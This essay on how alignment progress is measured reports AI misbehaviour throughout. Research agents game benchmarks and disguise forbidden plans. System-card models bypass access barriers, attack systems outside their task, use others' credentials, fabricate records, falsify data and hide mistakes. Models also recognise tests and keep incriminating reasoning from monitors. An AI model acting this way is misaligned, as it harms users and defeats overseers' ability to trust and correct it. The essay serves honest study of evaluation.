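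The agents mostly refined published methods. On sycophancy, 98% of their proposals trained the model on its own non-sycophantic answers, and on power seeking, 95% used one family of training methods. When Chen and colleagues accepted only ideas that another AI system rated as novel, the winning method for power seeking did much better on Petri, but the one for sycophancy did worse. So Ngo is right that people or AI systems trying to raise a number will tend to stay close to what is known. That may be fine for a flaw like sycophancy, where researchers already understand roughly what they want to fix, but an agent that discovered a new kind of misalignment would have scored nothing for it.

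The agents cheated less than in April. Monitoring flagged 39 of the 1,601 attempts. In 26 of these, an agent resubmitted the same model to try to get a higher score by chance. In others, agents imitated the format of a benchmark or disguised a forbidden plan. None of the flagged attempts became a reported result. But the monitor was also Claude Opus 4.8, and it relied partly on agents revealing their intentions in their written reasoning. Anthropic warns that this might not work with future models.

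Finally, the weaker Claude Sonnet 5 tried to align an early version of Opus 4.8 that had not been through most of Anthropic's alignment training. After 60 hours, using about 2,400 training examples, it had closed 65% of the gap on Petri, against 72% for the released model. But the agent had been working to improve the Petri score, so here Petri was no longer an independent check, and the audit covered only the ten chosen failures. The result is therefore weak evidence that the agent nearly matched Anthropic's full procedure.

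Chen and colleagues acknowledge these limits. They didn't test whether the improvements survive further training on other tasks, and the methods may have damaged abilities they didn't measure. They also became more cautious between versions of the paper. The first version, *Automated Researchers Can Reliably Mitigate Alignment Failures*, described a benchmark as objective, in contrast to a fallible human. The later version drops "reliably" from the title, adds "well-characterized", and says only that the researchers specified the evaluations in advance.

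The new adjective matters because researchers can build a benchmark only for a failure they have already described. Chen and colleagues note that some failures are too new or too rare to have a benchmark, and that others may appear only after an AI system has worked on something for days. They worry that alignment could therefore improve more slowly than capability, where feedback is easier to get. *Automated alignment is harder than you think*, by Bowkis, Buhl and colleagues, describes a worse possibility. Because much of alignment research has no clear standard of success, AI systems doing this research could produce a convincing but badly wrong safety assessment, even without trying to deceive anyone.

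### Does the field already favour what it can measure?

John Wentworth, an independent alignment researcher, thinks most of the field has drifted towards easy problems. In *The Field of AI Alignment*, he calls this "streetlighting", after the joke about a drunk who looks for his keys under a street lamp because the light is better there. He argues that it happens mainly because selection favours people who work on easy problems, whether or not those are the right ones.

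He imagines two new researchers, Alice and Bob. Alice spends a few months on how to get a model to report what it really knows. She comes to understand why the problem is hard, realises that she is getting nowhere, and leaves for AI policy. Bob works on debate, a proposal in which AI systems argue in front of a human judge. He gets some small results, feels that he is making progress, and stays. His results also give him something to show an employer or a funder, which Alice lacks. If this happens often enough, the field fills up with people like Bob, who then advise the next generation.

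Wentworth's argument shows that growth in a research area is weak evidence of progress, because an area with quick, visible results would grow whether or not it was the right one to work on. The argument doesn't show that popular research is worthless, since Wentworth admits that the easy things could turn out to be the right ones.

The story of Alice and Bob is an illustration, and other researchers have challenged it. One objected that Alice may have been wrong to give up, since an approach can look hopeless in theory and still work in practice. Another compared Wentworth to the experts who once dismissed neural networks as shallow pattern matching. Work they considered superficial proved fruitful, and some of the most important early papers got little attention. Wentworth answered that researchers should ask whether a result will still matter once the rest of the problem is solved. That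 is a good question, but nobody can currently answer it with a score.

Adopting a metric could make the selection stronger or weaker. If the tests are easy, Bob gets a rising number to put in his grant application, while Alice still has nothing. If the tests are hard, the metric might show that Bob's small results don't help anyone find a hidden flaw.

In his reply to Ngo, Marks argued that a good way to show that an insight is real is to solve a problem that nobody else can solve. In 1945, for example, atomic physicists showed their understanding by producing a much bigger explosion per gram than earlier physicists would have thought possible. People could see that the theory was right about something without understanding it. The problem can be a toy one, and researchers can choose it after having the insight, so this standard doesn't require them to predict where the next big idea will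 come from.

The history of saliency maps shows why such a test is needed. These pictures are meant to show which parts of an image a neural network used to classify it, and they often look convincing. In 2018, Adebayo and colleagues found that some of the methods gave equally convincing pictures for a network with random weights, which had learned nothing. Anyone who had tried to fix a faulty network with the maps would probably have found the problem sooner.

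Researchers can easily be wrong about what nobody else can do, though. Marks and his colleagues once used their understanding of a model's internals to stop it from relying on gender when it guessed people's professions from their biographies. Their method beat the only reasonable alternative they could think of. Marks later learned that deleting the gendered words from the biographies worked about as well. Similarly, the April experiment would be better evidence of insight if more than two people had spent more than a week on the problem first.

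Even a real insight may have little to do with aligning a superintelligence, so passing Marks's test doesn't fully answer Wentworth. Roger's suggestion would help more. He thinks the most valuable thing test designers can do is build model organisms whose flaws no existing method can find. A researcher who then found such a flaw would have made progress on something hard, and a funder could see that without having to trust her judgment. But if Alice worked on such a model for two years and failed, her score would still be zero, and the funder would need some other way to tell whether she had learned anything.

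## Do better-behaved models show that alignment research is progressing?

AI companies publish scores for how often their models misbehave, and some of these have fallen steeply. In one test, an AI agent doing office work runs into a barrier, such as an "access denied" message. GPT-5.6 Sol tried to get round the barrier in 64% of runs, and its successor GPT-6 Astra did so in 19%, according to OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), the safety report released with the model.

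People draw up to three conclusions from a result like this:

- The score fell, meaning that the new model misbehaves less on this test.
- The new model is safer in use, meaning that it also does less harm when people give it real work.
- Alignment research caused the improvement.

Developers can usually show that a score fell. They have less evidence about real use, and very little about causes.

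### How OpenAI looks for misbehaviour

In a post from late 2026, OpenAI describes three ways it measures alignment. It calls them proxies because nobody can test a model in every situation it might encounter.

Fixed tests give every model the same tasks and marking scheme. OpenAI often writes one after discovering a fault, such as a model hiding an obstacle that kept it from finishing its task. These tests are good for comparing models and noticing when an old fault has come back. But they only cover known faults, and a model may recognise them as tests.

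OpenAI also monitors its models during training and while its own staff use them, which can reveal faults that nobody had thought to test for. For example, a user told one agent not to send messages on Slack, a workplace chat program, and the agent applied the instruction to security alerts and disabled them. Business Today's *From rogue uploads to hallucinated data* reports that GPT-5.6 Sol, while still in development, wrote hidden notes telling itself to conceal mistakes from users.

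Misbehaviour rates from this kind of monitoring are hard to compare because the work changes. If staff trust a new model with harder jobs and more access, it may misbehave more often than the old one even if it would have behaved better on the old jobs. Monitors also miss some misbehaviour. When a safeguard blocks an action, OpenAI can't see what the model would have done next.

Finally, OpenAI gives auditor agents a lot of computing power to search for misbehaviour. They change the task, see how the model responds and try again. They have caught models using other people's credentials, and making up records to replace lost ones without telling the user. An auditor can find failures that are too rare or too dangerous to wait for, but its search doesn't measure how often they will happen. If it finds twenty failures in one model and ten in the next, the second model may be better or the auditor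 may have had less luck. Tests with planted flaws can help measure how good the auditor is.

OpenAI turns the failures that auditors find into new fixed tests and retires tests that have become too easy. When it tested Anthropic's Claude 4 models, OpenAI wrote that it tries to move beyond any test on which models perform perfectly. That makes sense for finding faults, but it means OpenAI stops tracking scores on a test just as they get good. The Astra card says that scores in earlier cards are generally not comparable with its own, so the most reliable way to compare two models is to run both on the same version of a test.

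### How far did the scores fall?

The Astra card contains several comparisons of this kind:

| Test | What counts as misbehaviour | GPT-5.6 Sol | GPT-6 Astra |
|---|---|---|---|
| Warnings | Trying to get round a barrier | 64% | 19% |
| Automatic reviewer | Retrying or bypassing a command that the reviewer has refused | 5% | 0% |
| Hacking challenge | Attacking a system outside the assigned task | 55.4% | 0% |
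| Message board | Following improper instructions left there for agents | 52% | 0% |
| Office work | Unintended harm, such as an unauthorised payment | 18.8% | 3.4% |
| Office work, with rules on when to ask permission | The same | 8.0% | 3.0% |
| Replayed coding tasks | Serious misbehaviour flagged by a monitor | 0.135% | 0.063% |

The two rows for office work show how much the failure rates depend on the set-up. Giving Sol written rules on when to ask permission more than halved its failures. Users get those rules by default, so the change from 8.0% to 3.0% with the rules is closer to what they would notice than the change from 18.8% to 3.4% without them.

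Some of OpenAI's tests probably also make the newer model look better than it is. OpenAI built the hacking challenge after the Hugging Face break-in, and it builds some of its other safety tests around cases that its existing models handled badly. Suppose two models each fail 10% of tasks, independently of each other. If a developer builds a test only from tasks the old model failed, the old model will fail 100% of it and the new one about 10%, even though neither model is better.

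The replayed coding tasks avoid this problem because they come from ordinary use. OpenAI took 54,218 tasks that its staff had given to Codex, its coding agent. It removed the last step of each conversation and had both models produce it, with another AI system simulating the tools. The monitor flagged serious misbehaviour 73 times for Sol and 34 times for Astra, a difference unlikely to be due to chance alone. But Astra searched for credentials more often than Sol.

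Scores don't improve with every new model. OpenAI reported that GPT-5.6 was more likely than GPT-5.5 to go beyond what the user intended. GPT-6.2 Astra, from late 2026, performed about as well as GPT-6 Astra on most alignment tests but was more likely to leave known obstacles out of its reports, according to its system card, as quoted in Zvi Mowshowitz's *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*.

The UK's AI Security Institute also found serious misbehaviour in GPT-6 Astra. It put the model in simulated hacking exercises where somebody seemed to have left internet access on by accident. Astra sometimes attacked open-source software projects outside the exercise, for example by inventing people to win the developers' trust. OpenAI's card reports such behaviour in 60 of 499 runs when the instructions didn't mention internet access, and in 2 of 500 when they ruled it out more explicitly.

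### Does the model know that it is a test?

Evaluation awareness is a model's recognition that it is being tested, which may change how it behaves. Apollo Research, an organisation that tests AI systems for deception, gave both models a simulated research task. Sol falsified data in 36 of 100 runs and Astra in 17 of 10,000. But in other samples, Astra wrote in its reasoning that it was probably in a test 41.1% of the time at a high reasoning setting and 50.6% at the highest, compared with 27.7% for GPT-5.5 at the high setting. Apollo, which had only three days for testing, concluded that the low rates of misbehaviour were not substantial evidence for or against Astra's alignment.

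Astra also showed more awareness of being tested in the replayed coding tasks, at 9.6% against 2.8% for Sol. OpenAI therefore repeated the comparison without the tasks in which either model had mentioned being in a test, and Astra still had about 57% fewer serious flags than Sol. This makes test awareness a less likely explanation for Astra's lower number of flags, but OpenAI could only remove the tasks in which a model had written that it might be in a test.

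Another problem is that OpenAI identified misbehaviour in these tasks by judging the models' written reasoning, and according to the same card, Astra is less likely than Sol to write down anything incriminating. The monitor may therefore have missed some misbehaviour that it would have caught in Sol. This probably affects the figures for deception more than those for damage, since a monitor can detect that an agent has deleted somebody's files whatever the agent wrote beforehand.

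Models can become more aware of being tested without anyone training them for it. OpenAI uses "metagaming" to mean reasoning about how somebody will grade or monitor a task, rather than about the task itself. In o3 and newer models, metagaming increased during training meant to improve capabilities. Schoen and Nitishinskaya (2026) write in *Metagaming matters for training, evaluation, and oversight* that awareness of testing has already influenced the results of alignment tests.

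A model that thinks it is being tested can look worse than it is, as well as better. OpenAI found that models with high rates of metagaming respected warnings more often in real use than in comparable tests. Its experiments suggest that the difference depends partly on what the model thinks the test is for. For example, a model might treat a locked folder in a test as a puzzle it is supposed to solve, but leave a customer's locked folder alone.

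The test still helped to rank the models, because those that scored better also tended to do better in real use. Suppose that one model ignores 40% of warnings in a test and 10% in real use, while another ignores 20% and 6%. The test correctly identifies the second model as better, but a company that assumed the model would also ignore 20% of warnings in real use would be overestimating the rate by more than three times. Such a test is good enough for choosing between two training methods, but to decide whether to release a model, the company also needs to know how often it ignores warnings in real use.

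Developers can check predictions of that number once people start using the model. *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*, a paper from OpenAI, describes a method that replays real conversations with a new model and estimates how often it will misbehave after release. In 8 of the 11 cases where the frequency of a kind of misbehaviour changed by a factor of at least 1.5, the forecast was more accurate than assuming no change. The models identified the replays as tests about as rarely as they did conversations in real use, but they identified traditional tests much more often.

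Eleven cases is a small sample, and this kind of check counts only misbehaviour that monitors detect. But a progress metric needs checks like this, in which researchers make a prediction in advance and see the result soon afterwards. The method is harder to apply when the model uses tools, because mistakes in the simulated tool responses can reveal to the model that it is in a simulation.

### From a test score to safety in use

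Most published safety benchmarks have had no such check. *How Should AI Safety Benchmarks Benchmark Safety?* (Yu, Engelmann and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 210 of them. Only 38% based their definitions or measures on an established framework, a regulation or a social standard. 68% used isolated single-turn tests, in which the model gets one message and gives one answer. Such tests poorly reproduce the conditions of an agent that works for hours with access to somebody's email. Yu and colleagues sorted the benchmarks by hand and describe the counts as indicative rather than precise.

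They also found that 79% of the benchmarks relied mainly or entirely on pass-or-fail rates, and that only 36 of the 210 distinguished harms by severity. When severity is ignored, a model that goes from giving ten rude answers to leaking one password would appear to have improved by 90%. And 81% of the benchmarks tested only for known risks, using predefined prompts.

Even scores with the same name can measure different things. Solanke found that a "safety score" in one benchmark may measure whether a model keeps a secret, and in another how safe its medical answers are. A high refusal rate is good when the benchmark counts refusals of harmful requests, but bad when it counts refusals of harmless ones. Averaging scores like these across benchmarks would produce a meaningless number.

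Yu and colleagues suggest multiplying a model's failure rate by how often people make the kind of request in question. Claude 3 Haiku, an older Anthropic model, refused 97.8% of test requests about self-harm and 95.1% of those involving hate speech. In a collection of real conversations, these topics made up 0.05% and 0.14% of queries. The estimates are therefore:

- Self-harm: (1 − 0.978) × 0.0005, or about 1 failure in 100,000 queries.
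- Hate speech: (1 − 0.951) × 0.0014, or about 7 failures in 100,000 queries.

The refusal rates look nearly the same, but one kind of failure would be about six times as common as the other. The calculation doesn't show which kind does more harm, and it assumes that real requests are as hard to handle as the ones in the test.

Total harm also depends on how much people use the model. Suppose a company runs a million tasks a day, and the models seriously misbehave at the same rates as in the replayed coding tasks. Sol would produce about 1,350 incidents a day and Astra about 630. But if Astra is so useful that customers give it three million tasks a day, it would produce about 1,900 incidents, more than Sol, even though each task is safer.

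*GPT-6 Astra: The System Card, Alignment and What Comes Next*, a LessWrong post criticising the Astra card, objects to drawing conclusions about alignment from numbers on everyday tasks, and accuses both OpenAI and Anthropic of doing so. The objection is too strong for today's products, because misbehaviour on everyday tasks is much of what customers need to know about. It is more convincing for systems that people can't supervise, because a count of careless mistakes is weak evidence of what such a system would do with a real chance to take control.

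### Do safety scores just measure capability?

If a model really has become safer, alignment research may still not deserve the credit, because more capable models do better on many safety tests anyway. Ren, Basart and colleagues (2024), in *Safetywashing*, were the first to examine this systematically. "Safetywashing" is their word for presenting improvements in capability as progress on safety. They measured it in three steps:

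1. They collected the scores of 26 chat models on 12 tests of general ability, such as mathematics and common sense.
2. They used principal component analysis, a statistical method that finds the weighted combination of scores on which the models differ most. This combination accounted for about 71% of the variation, and they used it as each model's capability score.
3. They ranked the models by capability and by their score on each safety benchmark, and calculated the correlation between the two rankings. They give it as a percentage, from 100% for identical rankings to −100% for exactly opposite ones.

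Ren and colleagues treated anything below 40% as low. For comparison, the capability tests had an average correlation of 67.5% with each other.

| Benchmark | What it tests | Correlation with capability |
|---|---|---|
| QuALITY | Understanding long texts, used in research on supervising AI | 88.8% |
| ETHICS | Recognising everyday moral norms | 82.2% |
| TruthfulQA | Avoiding common misconceptions | 81.2% |
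| MT-Bench | Giving answers that people would prefer | 78.7% |
| Discrim-Eval | Treating demographic groups equally in decisions | 33.2% |
| MACHIAVELLI | Behaving ethically in text adventure games | −49.9% |
| Sycophancy | Not simply repeating the user's preferred answer | −66.8% |

So a developer could have raised its scores on the first four benchmarks just by training a bigger model. On the last two, more capable models did worse. Ren and colleagues suggest that tests of what a model knows about ethics may track capability more closely than tests of how it behaves, but they warn against assuming this without measuring it.

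Even the choice of formula can affect how closely a measure of calibration, which is how well a model's confidence matches its accuracy, tracks accuracy itself. Two common measures differed widely for the same chat models. The Brier score had a 95.5% correlation with accuracy, because its formula also rewards right answers, while RMS calibration error had a correlation of only 20.1%.

A high correlation doesn't prove that capability caused the better scores. Newer models tend to be more capable and to have had better alignment training, so the training might have caused them instead. Ren and colleagues provide some evidence against this explanation. They also tested base models, which haven't yet had the extra training that turns a model into a chatbot, and the correlation for TruthfulQA was still 69.7%.

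Improvements that come from capability can still be real. A model that understands instructions better will delete the wrong file less often, which helps its user whether or not alignment research contributed. A low correlation with capability doesn't make a benchmark good, since random scores would have one too. These results also come from chat models of 2024 or earlier, so they don't show how closely scores on the newer tests of agents correlate with capability.

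### Misbehaviour falls from 10% to 4%

Capability, awareness and alignment research can all contribute to one score. In a hypothetical example, a company runs a test 1,000 times on each of two models. The old model misbehaves in 100 runs and the new one in 40, so the misbehavior rate falls from 10% to 4%.

Suppose the old model never recognises the test, while the new model recognises it in 200 of its 1,000 runs and behaves perfectly in those. The new model's 40 failures then come from the other 800 runs, so it misbehaves in 40 / 800 = 5% of the runs where it doesn't recognise the test. If real tasks resemble the test, 5% is a better estimate for real use than the overall rate of 4%.

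The company also trains a copy of the new model without the new alignment methods. The copy is just as capable, and it misbehaves in 7% of the runs in which it doesn't recognise the test. It does better than the old model because it gets stuck less often, and so has less reason to take a forbidden short cut. The fall of six percentage points then breaks down as follows:

- Capability accounts for 3 points, from 10% to 7%.
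- The alignment methods account for 2 points, from 7% to 5%.
- Recognising the test accounts for 1 point, from 5% to 4%.

The score fell by 60% and misbehaviour in real use fell by 50%, but only a third of the fall in the score came from alignment research. This breakdown is slightly arbitrary. The old model had more failures to remove, so the same methods might have lowered its score by more than 2 points.

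Without the extra copy and some way of detecting awareness, the company would know only the 10% and 4% scores, which are also compatible with no improvement. If the new model had recognised the test in 600 runs and behaved perfectly in those, its 40 failures would have come from the other 400, and its real failure rate would still be 10%.

Mowshowitz uses similar reasoning about GPT-6.2 Astra. Its system card reports more signs of evaluation awareness than in GPT-6 Astra, and he expects tests to become more misleading over time. He therefore thinks similar scores mean developers are losing ground. In the example, a score of 4% implies a real rate of 5% if the model recognises a fifth of the tests, and 8% if it recognises half. But this reasoning assumes that models behave better when they notice a test, and OpenAI's study of warnings found cases where they behaved worse.

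### Did alignment research make GPT-6 Astra behave better?

Capability alone probably doesn't explain Astra's lower scores. GPT-5.6 was more capable than GPT-5.5 in some areas, such as cybersecurity, but more likely to overstep its instructions. OpenAI's *Introducing GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol* reports that GPT-6.2 Astra scored 9 percentage points higher than GPT-6 Astra on a test of scientific work, while its alignment scores hardly changed. If greater capability were enough to improve behaviour, both newer models should have behaved better than their predecessors.

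That leaves OpenAI's alignment work as a plausible cause, along with evaluation awareness. The Astra card credits changes throughout training, from the choice of data to how OpenAI graded the model's behaviour. OpenAI also reports that it built the tests with warnings and the automatic reviewer after it finished training Astra, so the model can't have been trained on them. But when a company changes many things at once, a better result doesn't show which of them helped, so methods that had no effect get credit too.

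To test whether an alignment method makes a model behave better, a developer can train two copies of the model that differ only in whether the method was used. Chen and colleagues did something close to this when they tested small models before and after applying a single alignment method. Retraining a flagship model from scratch for every method would be extremely expensive, so developers would have to run most of these experiments on smaller models, and the results might not carry over to larger ones.

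Even a perfect experiment would show only that a method works on the behaviour tested. The method might be years old, so the result doesn't necessarily mean the field has learned anything new.

### Why OpenAI shelved GPT-6.1 Astra

Developers can act on a bad score without knowing what caused it. In September 2026, OpenAI cancelled the planned October release of GPT-6.1 Astra. *OpenAI shelves next-gen GPT-6.1 Astra model release over safety concerns* (Rai, 2026) quotes Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety systems, as saying that the model "didn't quite meet the bar" for staying within its authority and telling users what it had done. Free Press Journal's *'More Deceptive Than Predecessor'* reports that the model did worse than its predecessor on two safety evaluations, but does not identify them.

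The model had improved in other ways. NDTV Profit's *OpenAI Cancels GPT-6.1 Astra Debut After Tests Flag Safety Concerns* reports that it was less likely to give up when a task became hard. The two changes may be related, since an agent that keeps trying has more chances to get around a barrier. Averaging all its scores might have hidden the problem.

OpenAI could decide to hold back the model without knowing how far anyone was from solving alignment, because it had a standard for release and evidence that the model fell short of it. The test may have exaggerated the problem, as the study of warnings suggests can happen, but in that case OpenAI lost only some revenue and time. Ignoring an accurate test would have given its customers an agent that exceeded its authority and misreported its work.

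A good score wouldn't have justified a release in the same way, because the model might have recognised the tests or had faults they didn't cover. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (November 2026) reports that the company has since introduced safety cases, which are structured arguments, with evidence for each claim, that a system is safe enough for a stated use. To make one, the company has to explain why a model that scores well on tests should also behave well in real use, which readers would have to assume if they were given only the scores.

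The number of cancelled releases wouldn't be a useful measure of progress either, because it would rise whether models got worse or companies got stricter.

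## Can experts recognise progress that no test can confirm?

A safety case is an argument, so somebody has to read it and decide whether it is right. In an essay on automating alignment research, Carlsmith asks how far people can trust decisions like that. He sorts research by how people evaluate it:

- Some research raises a number. In alignment, a team might lower the rate at which a model flatters its users.
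- Some resembles what he calls normal science. Researchers run experiments or check proofs, then discuss what the results mean and what to try next. Most work on model organisms is of this kind.
- Some is conceptual. People evaluate it mainly by thinking and arguing about it, because no experiment or proof can settle the matter in time. Examples include overall safety strategies and descriptions of how AI systems might take control.

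A piece of work's category depends on the tools available for checking it, whatever kind of thinking went into it. Einstein's theory of relativity was a conceptual breakthrough, but Carlsmith doesn't count it as conceptual research, because physicists could check its mathematics and test its predictions. Research can also change category. When Geoffrey Irving and colleagues proposed AI debate in 2018, they could do little more than argue that it might work. Models have since become good enough at arguing that researchers can run proper experiments.

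Carlsmith trusts evaluation least in the conceptual category, mostly because of its track record. Physicists and biologists have often reached agreement, which he attributes in large part to experiments and formal methods. Work seems harder to judge in fields where these tools are less available. Neuroscientists have limited access to living brains, for example, and economists often can't run controlled experiments. In philosophy and futurism, where people have little except thought and argument, disagreements are widespread and tend to persist. Carlsmith thinks philosophers have made some progress anyway, but he wouldn't want to rely on people's ability to recognise it.

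Alignment experts disagree about which existing research is good. That complicates Leike's plan to build an AI system that does alignment research as well as the best humans, because somebody has to decide who those humans are. Carlsmith is cautiously optimistic that researchers can build such a system mostly through experiments, but he expects that getting from there to a safe superintelligence will also take conceptual work. Even the safety case for the automated researcher would be partly conceptual, since somebody has to combine many kinds of evidence into one estimate of the risk.

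### Experiments depend on concepts too

Wentworth replied that conceptual work matters more in normal science than this division suggests. He had looked up how long nerve cells take to reabsorb certain chemical messengers and found figures of about 1 millisecond and about 10 milliseconds.

Wentworth imagines a scientist called Emma who accepts only what she can test. Emma repeats both experiments and gets the same two results. She tries other methods, and most of them give 10 milliseconds. She concludes that biology is messy and that measurements sometimes depend on the method. Wentworth thinks one team unknowingly made a false assumption. The chemical can leave the gap between two cells before any cell has reabsorbed it, so an experiment that times how fast the gap clears underestimates how long reabsorption takes. Emma could repeat that experiment for years without finding the mistake.

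He expects that some alignment experiments also measure something other than what their designers think, though he can't say which. Tests of whether a model respects barriers could be an example, if they partly measure whether the model notices it is being tested.

Carlsmith answered that thinking of the false assumption takes conceptual skill, but that people can test it once somebody has pointed it out. Wentworth accepted this for mistakes that somebody points out. If he asks an AI system whether a paper is missing an important idea and it names one, he can usually check whether it is right, but if it answers that the paper looks fine, he can't check that nothing is missing. The same is true when the reviewer is human, so a company learns more from an expert's objection to a safety case than from an expert's approval.

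### Yudkowsky and Christiano

Eliezer Yudkowsky, who co-founded the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), went much further in *AGI Ruin* (2022), writing that the field "does not have a recognition function to distinguish real progress if it took place". He thought an extra billion dollars would produce mostly noise. His explanation, which resembles Wentworth's story about streetlighting, is that people choose problems on which they can appear to succeed, publish a paper claiming success, and get funding.

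Yudkowsky judges alignment work himself, so he doesn't mean that nobody can tell good work from bad. In 2017, for example, he criticised a paper on how to train AI systems that don't learn to resist interruption. He thought it was far weaker than other work by one of its authors, who had had to simplify the ideas and leave out the caveats to get it published. He complains that the field as a whole can't make these distinctions when it decides whom to hire and fund and what to publish. A funder who accepts this complaint still has to decide whether Yudkowsky's judgment is better than the publisher's.

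Scientists usually get past this difficulty by collecting more direct evidence, according to another comment on Carlsmith's essay. Some work out the right answer early, from hints and indirect evidence, and then gather stronger evidence until the doubters have to give in, as happened with plate tectonics. Nobody can do this in philosophy, so people with bad ideas keep their positions and hire others who think like them. If alignment is similar, some experts may already recognise progress reliably, but outsiders have no good way to tell which ones.

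Paul Christiano agreed with much of Yudkowsky's diagnosis in his reply, *Where I agree and disagree with Eliezer* (2022). He thought many alignment projects make no progress on the key difficulties, partly because researchers drift towards whatever is tractable. He also expected that companies could build valuable AI products without solving alignment, so commercial failures wouldn't force them to solve it in time. He wrote that people would have to rely unusually heavily on careful reasoning to answer some of the highest-level questions.

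But Christiano thought Yudkowsky had confused the claim that researchers have to succeed on the first attempt that really matters with the claim that they can learn nothing from experiments before then. The first may be true without the second, and Christiano thought researchers could learn a lot. They can study small-scale versions of alignment failures, for instance, and try to meet standards for understanding a model's internals that nobody can meet yet. He also wrote that verification is "much, much easier than generation in virtually every domain".

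In that last remark, Christiano was answering a narrower point than the one about a recognition function. Yudkowsky had argued that people couldn't check the plans of a very capable AI system, and Christiano took this to include the system's contributions to alignment research. The two points are related, though, because anyone who could check an alignment proposal written by such a system could presumably check one written by a colleague.

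### Easier to check, or easy to check?

Leike also claimed that alignment research is easier to check than to write, as one of his five reasons for optimism in *Why I'm optimistic about our alignment approach* (2022). Even if a proposal is easier to check than to write, it can still be too hard to check. In *My AI Model Delta Compared To Christiano*, Wentworth guesses that Christiano believes the stronger claim that checking solutions is generally easy. Other forum users replied that Wentworth had misread Christiano.

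The comparison may be enough for a funder picking the better of two proposals, but a company about to rely on a proposal needs to know that its reviewers would have caught a fatal flaw. Leike made a similar distinction in the discussion of his post *A minimal viable product for alignment* (2022). He thought it unlikely that people could reject every bad proposal without help, but he was fairly optimistic about people working with AI assistants. He added that it would be acceptable for reviewers to reject many good proposals, because an AI system can always write more.

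One participant in that discussion tried to quantify the danger. Suppose that 2^200 possible documents would look like promising alignment proposals to a human reviewer, and that 2^100 of these are correct. An AI system that picked a promising document at random would have a 1 in 2^100 chance of finding a correct one, which is practically zero. A reviewer given five years instead of a day would rule out many of the bad documents, but far too few to make a correct pick likely.

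These figures are invented. Another participant objected that the same calculation would count equally against human research. People don't pick their proposals at random from everything that looks convincing, and a researcher who is trying to be right will produce a correct proposal far more often than the calculation implies. So reviewers can rely partly on what they know about the author. Carlsmith calls this evaluating the process as well as the output, and notes that people have less of this evidence about AI systems. The evidence is also weaker for human researchers whose funding depends on impressing reviewers, because they have a reason to choose whatever looks convincing.

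One participant also brought up cryptography, where experts have often trusted convincing arguments with hidden flaws. Another objected that recognising an attack on a cipher is still easier than thinking of one. The first replied with the example of AES, a widely used cipher. He guessed that inventing it took perhaps a tenth of the effort that cryptographers had spent learning what makes a cipher secure. Even now, nobody can prove that AES is secure. Both participants could be right if checking takes little effort once people know what to look for, but learning what to look for takes up most of the research. Alignment researchers seem to be still learning what to look for.

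### What evidence would separate the two views?

Yudkowsky and Christiano should expect different results if experts reviewed arguments containing known mistakes. Researchers could collect 40 detailed safety arguments, ask a separate team to put a serious error into 20 of them, and give reviewers a week with each. The result would favour Christiano's view if reviewers found 19 of the errors in much less time than the arguments had taken to write, and Yudkowsky's if they approved eight of the faulty arguments. Planted errors might be easier to spot than natural ones, though, an objection critics also raised to planted flaws in models.

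Conceptual claims that later became testable would provide more realistic evidence. For example, researchers have long argued about whether an AI system would behave well in training to avoid being changed, and they can now study this in real models. Somebody could collect old claims like this, record how confident various experts were at the time, and compare that confidence with the results of later experiments. Experts who did well would earn some trust on claims that nobody can test yet, but only some, because the claims that became testable first were probably the easiest to judge.

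Commenters on *reevaluating agi ruin in 2026* already argue about how much better Christiano's predictions have been than Yudkowsky's. One thinks the margin isn't wide and mentions a bet Christiano lost about AI and the International Mathematical Olympiad. But much of this argument is about how fast AI would improve, and someone could forecast that well and still judge alignment research poorly.

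None of this evidence would settle what happens when the author is much smarter than the reviewers. The first test would use only arguments written by humans, and the second would use arguments about systems that people can still mostly understand.

### Six researchers compare fifteen documents

*Valuing research works by eliciting comparisons from EA researchers* (Nuño Sempere, 2022) provides some direct evidence on how consistent expert judgments of research are. It reports an experiment with six researchers connected to effective altruism, a movement that tries to find the most effective ways of doing good and funds a lot of AI safety research. Sempere had hoped to use their answers to create a unit of research value.

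The researchers compared 15 documents on alignment and other subjects, ranging from a forum comment to Claude Shannon's founding paper on information theory. An app showed two documents at a time and asked how many times as valuable one was as the other. Its sorting procedure prevented circular rankings, such as A above B, B above C and C above A. A paper on Goodhart's law served as the reference point, with a value of 1. Each person spent one to two hours on the task.

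The researchers ranked the documents in fairly similar orders, but they disagreed widely about how much more valuable one document was than another. Fin Moorhouse judged the most valuable document to be worth about 126,000 (10^5.1) times as much as the least valuable, while Gavin Leech put the factor at about four trillion (10^12.6). The average exponent was 7.6.

A wide range may be reasonable. Leech defended his by comparing a short wiki entry with *Superintelligence*, Nick Bostrom's 2014 book on the dangers of advanced AI. He estimated that the entry had 100,000 times fewer readers, concerned an issue at least 1,000 times less important, and contained 1,000 times fewer new points. Multiplying those gives a factor of 10^11.

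The researchers also contradicted themselves. Misha Yagudin valued one document at twice a second, the second at 100 times a third, and the third at twice a fourth. Those answers imply that the first was worth 400 times as much as the fourth (2 × 100 × 2), but when he compared the two directly, he said 33. One of Leech's comparisons came out as 10 by one route and 50,000 by another, although he had been trying to be consistent. Sempere combined such figures with a geometric mean, which would turn 400 and 33 into about 115, but the average doesn't show which of Yagudin's answers was closer to the truth.

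An hour or two is very little time for such hard questions, and some participants weren't sure what "value" meant. One participant, Linch Zhang, commented that he has little intuition for a piece of research's impact unless he has thought about it deeply, because so much depends on whether one particular funder or researcher acted on it. Leech suggested that the participants should discuss their largest disagreements and then rate the documents again. That would probably bring their ratings closer together, partly because they would share facts and partly because some people are more persuasive than others.

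The results are still worrying for anyone who allocates grants by expert opinion. If experts agree on how projects rank, a funder can use their judgments to choose the best one. But to decide whether one large project is worth more than fifty small ones, she also needs to know how much more valuable one project is than another. Sempere expected the six researchers to influence several million dollars of grants, and guessed that the funders themselves were no more consistent.

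### LessWrong's annual review

LessWrong, a forum where many alignment researchers publish, gives people more time before they judge a post. Each winter since 2019, its users have nominated, reviewed and voted on posts from the previous calendar year, which are by then about one to two years old.

By then, voters can see whether other researchers have used an idea, whether anyone has found a mistake in it, and whether they themselves still remember it. The delay removes some of the effect of fashion, but it is short compared with the decades that Nobel committees often take, and unlike the committees, voters don't know how things turned out. Voters also come from the community that liked the posts, and they can see how popular each one was.

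The review for 2022 included Christiano's reply to Yudkowsky. One reviewer treated the two men as representing two camps, with most safety researchers in industry siding with Christiano and most people at MIRI with Yudkowsky. If voters prefer posts from their own camp, the result depends largely on how many people from each camp vote.

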